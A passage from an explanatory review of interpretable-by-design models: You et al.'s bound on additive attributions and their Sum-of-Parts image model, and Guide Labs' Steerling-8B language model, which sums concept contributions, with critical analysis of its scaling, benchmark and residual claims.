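| 4 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |

You et al. write the search for the best contributions as a linear program, an optimisation problem that has a second, "dual" problem. Any valid solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the total error of any contributions. They find that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

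The total error grows exponentially, but the number of deletions also doubles with each extra feature, and the average error per deletion in the table doesn't grow. However, the errors that people are most likely to notice are larger than average. With ten features, the total error is smallest when each feature contributes 0.2. Most deletions remove about half the features, and for those the predicted fall is close to the true fall of 1. If only one feature is removed, the predicted fall is 0.2, while the true fall is still 1.

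They also measure insertion error, which starts from an input of zeros and adds features. A single product isn't a good test because its output stays at 0 until every feature is present, so contributions of zero are wrong only when all of them are. They therefore use two overlapping products. The smallest case is x1·x2 + x2·x3, for which the best single-feature contributions are (0, 1, 0), with a total error of 2.

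The error disappears if the model can assign contributions to groups of features. If the groups {x1, x2} and {x2, x3} each contribute 1, adding x1 and x2 completes the first group and raises the output by 1, while removing x2 breaks both groups and lowers it by 2. These contributions give the correct change in output for every insertion and deletion. You et al. prove that m groups are enough for zero error on any polynomial with m terms.

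The groups have to match the terms of the function, and for a photograph nobody knows those terms in advance. A group can also be too large to explain much. For the product of ten features, the only group with zero error contains all ten, and it doesn't show how they combine.

You et al. describe the features in these products as correlated, but the theorem is about interactions, and statistically independent features can still be multiplied together. The paper also presents the bound as a limit on accuracy. This is true of a NAM with binary features, because the same fixed curves must also predict every input produced by deleting features. It isn't true of a model whose coefficients change with the input, such as a SENN, which can predict every input correctly by using different coefficients for each. For such a model, the theorem instead limits how well the contributions at one input predict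 the effects of removing features from it.

### Learning the groups

Before Sum-of-Parts, image models of this kind mostly used fixed groups of pixels. BagNet (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) scores patches of an image separately and combines the scores. This avoids scoring single pixels, which mean little on their own, but a fixed patch may contain half an ear and some grass, and no term can combine evidence from distant parts of the image.

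You and colleagues let a network choose the groups for each input. Their method has three parts:

- **A group generator.** An attention module looks at the whole input and produces up to 20 masks. Each mask keeps the 20% of image patches (or words) that it scores highest and hides the rest.
- **A backbone.** An existing network, which stays frozen, makes a separate prediction from each masked input.
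- **A group selector.** A second attention module gives each group a weight between 0 and 1. It uses a function called sparsemax, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

The output is the weighted sum of the backbone's predictions:

f(x) = c1·h(g1 ⊙ x) + … + cm·h(gm ⊙ x)

where g is a mask, h the backbone, c a weight, and ⊙ means that the mask hides everything outside the group. If three groups get logits of 4, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, they contribute 2.8, 0.3 and 0, and the output is 3.1. Training adjusts the generator and the selector, using only the correct answers and no information about which groups would be sensible.

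They tested the method on photographs from ImageNet-S, simulated maps of matter in the universe, and questions about short texts (MultiRC). They also turned post-hoc methods into baseline models by keeping only the top-scoring 20% of each input and having the backbone predict from that. FRESH, another baseline, selects a single group using attention scores.

| Model | Photographs, error | Matter maps, squared error | Text questions, error |
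|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone with the full input | 9.7% | 0.009 | 31.8% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 0.025 | 36.6% |
| Top 20% according to SHAP | 30.6% | 0.028 | 45.5% |
| FRESH | 53.7% | – | 38.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-explaining models on all three tasks, though a model built from RISE tied with it on text. On photographs, Sum-of-Parts had roughly half BagNet's error but still almost three times the backbone's, so learned groups remove much less of the accuracy loss in practice than the theorem allows.

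Sum-of-Parts also has an advantage in the comparison with SHAP because it can combine up to 20 groups, while the SHAP version uses only one. Accuracy stopped improving at about five groups, and cutting the number to two raised the error by six percentage points to about 33%, slightly worse than the SHAP version. The advantage therefore seems to come from using more of the image as well as from choosing better patches.

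On photographs, Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion score (0.930, against 0.878 for the SHAP version) and the best deletion score (0.109, where the next best among the more accurate models was above 0.4). On the other tasks, some competitors did better on deletion. Sum-of-Parts also got a perfect score for fidelity, which measures whether the contributions add up to the prediction, but any model that outputs their sum would too. As in the previous section, these scores come from different models, so they don't isolate the quality of the explanations.

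A less obvious danger is that the generator, which receives the whole image, could recognise a beagle and produce a mask whose shape stands for "beagle". The contents of the group would then explain little. To test for this, You and colleagues trained another network to predict the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.10% with masks from Sum-of-Parts, which is chance level, and 13.4% and 10.7% with masks from two post-hoc methods.

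This is good evidence against a hidden code, but not proof, because another network might find information that this one missed. A result of exactly chance is a little surprising, because the groups from Sum-of-Parts overlapped the labelled objects more than any other method's did, and an object's outline would probably reveal something about what it is. The masks from the post-hoc methods may therefore have revealed the label just by following an object's shape.

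Even without a leak, the contributions don't predict what happens when someone edits the image, because the network would recompute its terms, as a SENN does, here by choosing new groups and weights. This training also doesn't adapt the frozen backbone to images with 80% of their patches missing, so the validity condition from the section on measuring faithfulness may not hold.

Sum-of-Parts explains a new model, not the original backbone. This distinction is important for the matter maps, which cosmologists hoped to learn from. When predicting the universe's overall density of matter, Sum-of-Parts gave voids (regions with unusually little matter) an average weight of 50.7% and dense clusters 34.0%. Earlier work with post-hoc explanations had also found voids to be the most important feature in maps with little noise, which makes the result more credible. But the backbone's squared error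 was about a third of Sum-of-Parts' error, and the information that made the backbone more accurate may lie elsewhere in the maps.

### A language model that adds up concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that uses a sum at the network's output rather than its input. It computes the logit of each possible next word, or piece of a word, as a sum over concepts.

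The named concepts had to be defined before training, so a language model tagged 44 million passages of text and software grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, covering topics and qualities such as tone. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages with them. Steerling trained on the labelled text and also learned 101,196 further concepts that have no labels.

Steerling's main part is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. At each position in the text, it produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the output layer. In Steerling, a concept layer first splits it into three parts:

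h = (sum of k_i·K_i over labelled concepts) + (sum of u_j·U_j over unlabelled concepts) + ε

Here k_i is the activation of labelled concept i, from 0 to 1, and K_i is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers that represents the concept. u_j and U_j are the same quantities for unlabelled concepts, and the residual ε is what the concepts don't reproduce. The output layer is linear, so the logit splits in the same way. If W_y is the output layer's list of weights for word y, labelled concept i contributes k_i·(K_i·W_y) to that word's logit.

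Suppose the logit of "butter" is 4. The concept "baking" has an activation of 0.8 and an alignment with "butter" of 2.5, so it contributes 2. The unlabelled concepts contribute 1.5 and the residual contributes 0.5. Switching off "baking" with the residual held fixed lowers the logit to 2. Recalculating the residual would increase it by the 2 that was removed, so the logit would still be 4.

Because the residual is defined as the remainder, any concepts would give an exact sum, even random ones, so an exact sum is no evidence that the concepts are good. Training has to make them useful. It rewards the model for matching the concept labels, for using unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones miss, and for keeping the two kinds from overlapping. It also randomly drops the residual to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

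### A trained stand-in for missing words

Concept contributions don't identify which words in the prompt mattered. Finding those words requires comparing the prompt with a version in which a word is absent. Steerling is a diffusion language model trained to restore masked words, so the mask token can stand for an absent word without making the input unlike the model's training data.

Guide Labs computes its word scores using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline, rather than by masking one word at a time. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual words seem to be states the model was trained on, although Guide Labs describes the whole path that way. In between, each word is a blend of itself and the mask, and the training data contains no such blends. Masking a word and running the model again would be a more direct test, and it would use only the kinds of input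 the model was trained on.

### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained small diffusion models and small ordinary next-word prediction models, each with and without the concept layer, and fitted curves to show how prediction loss falls as training computation increases. For the next-word models, loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. For the diffusion models, the powers were −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it.

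Guide Labs summarises this as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. But the change was in the exponent, so the gap between the two curves varies with scale. It should shrink, because the models with concepts improve faster. Guide Labs warns that this faster improvement is probably exaggerated, because the smallest models were at a disadvantage. In a model with a main network of 10 million parameters, the concept layer makes up about 89% of the total.

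The evidence also covers a narrower range of computation than the headline suggests. Guide Labs writes of three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists for the small models with concepts differ by a factor of about 31. Steerling used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its loss of 2.72 was somewhat worse than the 2.61 that the best curve predicted, but a simple straight-line extrapolation was much further off, at 2.25. Guide Labs reports no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so nobody can directly measure the layer's effect on accuracy at that size.

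The concept layer is a small part of a large model. Each labelled concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to represent it, which comes to about 276 million parameters for the whole library. The unlabelled concepts use a compressed format and add little. Together they make up about 4% of Steerling. If the library stayed the same size, that share would fall below 1% in the largest models, because the main network grows faster than the concept layer. But Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and a million labelled ones in the present format would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as Steerling has now.

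Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. Steerling's average is about 11% lower in relative terms, which Guide Labs rounds to "within approximately 10%". Steerling outscored two of the six, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, and five similar models averaged 45.4%.

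These comparisons can't separate the concept layer's effect on accuracy from the effects of other differences. Steerling used less computation, and Guide Labs says its original training data contained too little mathematics and code. Guide Labs also attributes a fall in two benchmark scores to a schedule that hid too many words late in training. Training on a further 150 billion tokens made up much of the shortfall. The results do show that a language model with this structure can be useful, but the models it was compared with are small, date from 2023 to 2025, and are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

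### How much of the prediction do the concepts explain?

Guide Labs measures the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts as

(|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's total contribution to the logit, ignoring its sign. In the "butter" example, this is 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. Steerling's average was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, so the residual accounted for about 12% and 11%.

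The residual can matter more than this measure suggests, because contributions can cancel. If the labelled concepts contribute 6, the unlabelled ones −5 and the residual 1, the concepts' measured share is 92%, yet the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Guide Labs also removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The concepts then accounted for 100% of every prediction by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from about 36% to 31%. The residual evidently held useful information that neither kind of concept captured.

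More importantly, the 88% includes unlabelled concepts, which are three times as numerous as labelled ones, and the measure doesn't separate the two. Someone who learns that unlabelled concept 40,212 contributed 1.5 to a logit can trace that amount to the concept but can't tell what the concept represents.

### Which part of Steerling is additive?

Steerling is additive only in its last step, from concepts to logits. An ordinary 32-layer transformer computes the concepts from the text. The concept layer can show that "baking" added 2 to the logit of "butter", but not why the transformer activated "baking". Madsen and colleagues pointed out a similar problem with attention weights. Steerling's case is better because its concepts have trained meanings and their effect on the logit is exact. Still, changing one word in the prompt can change every activation, and we can't predict how from the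 contributions for the original prompt.

The exact sum also covers only one prediction at a time. To steer Steerling towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the activations in several transformer layers as well as to the final sum, so the effect also passes through the black-box part of the model. On a scale of 0 to 2, rated by a language model, steering expressed the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt of an earlier version (1.25 against 0.91), but the text was of lower quality (1.06 against 1.59).

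Guide Labs acknowledges the problem of concept leakage, where a variable carries information that its name doesn't cover. For example, a variable labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. In a pilot study, people rated how well concept names fitted the words most typical of each concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings suggest that the automatic names describe groups of text well, but they can't rule out leakage in Steerling's variables.

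A full explanation is also long. Late in training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts, so each word's explanation can still have up to 160 terms and a residual. By Lipton's definitions, the last step is partly decomposable because many of its terms have names, but nobody could simulate the model by hand.

Guide Labs uses the phrase "inherently interpretable" to mean "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", and says it doesn't claim that the entire model is human-understandable. One feature retrieves training passages that resemble an output. Guide Labs cautions that these passages are similar to the output in the model's internal representation, but didn't necessarily cause it.
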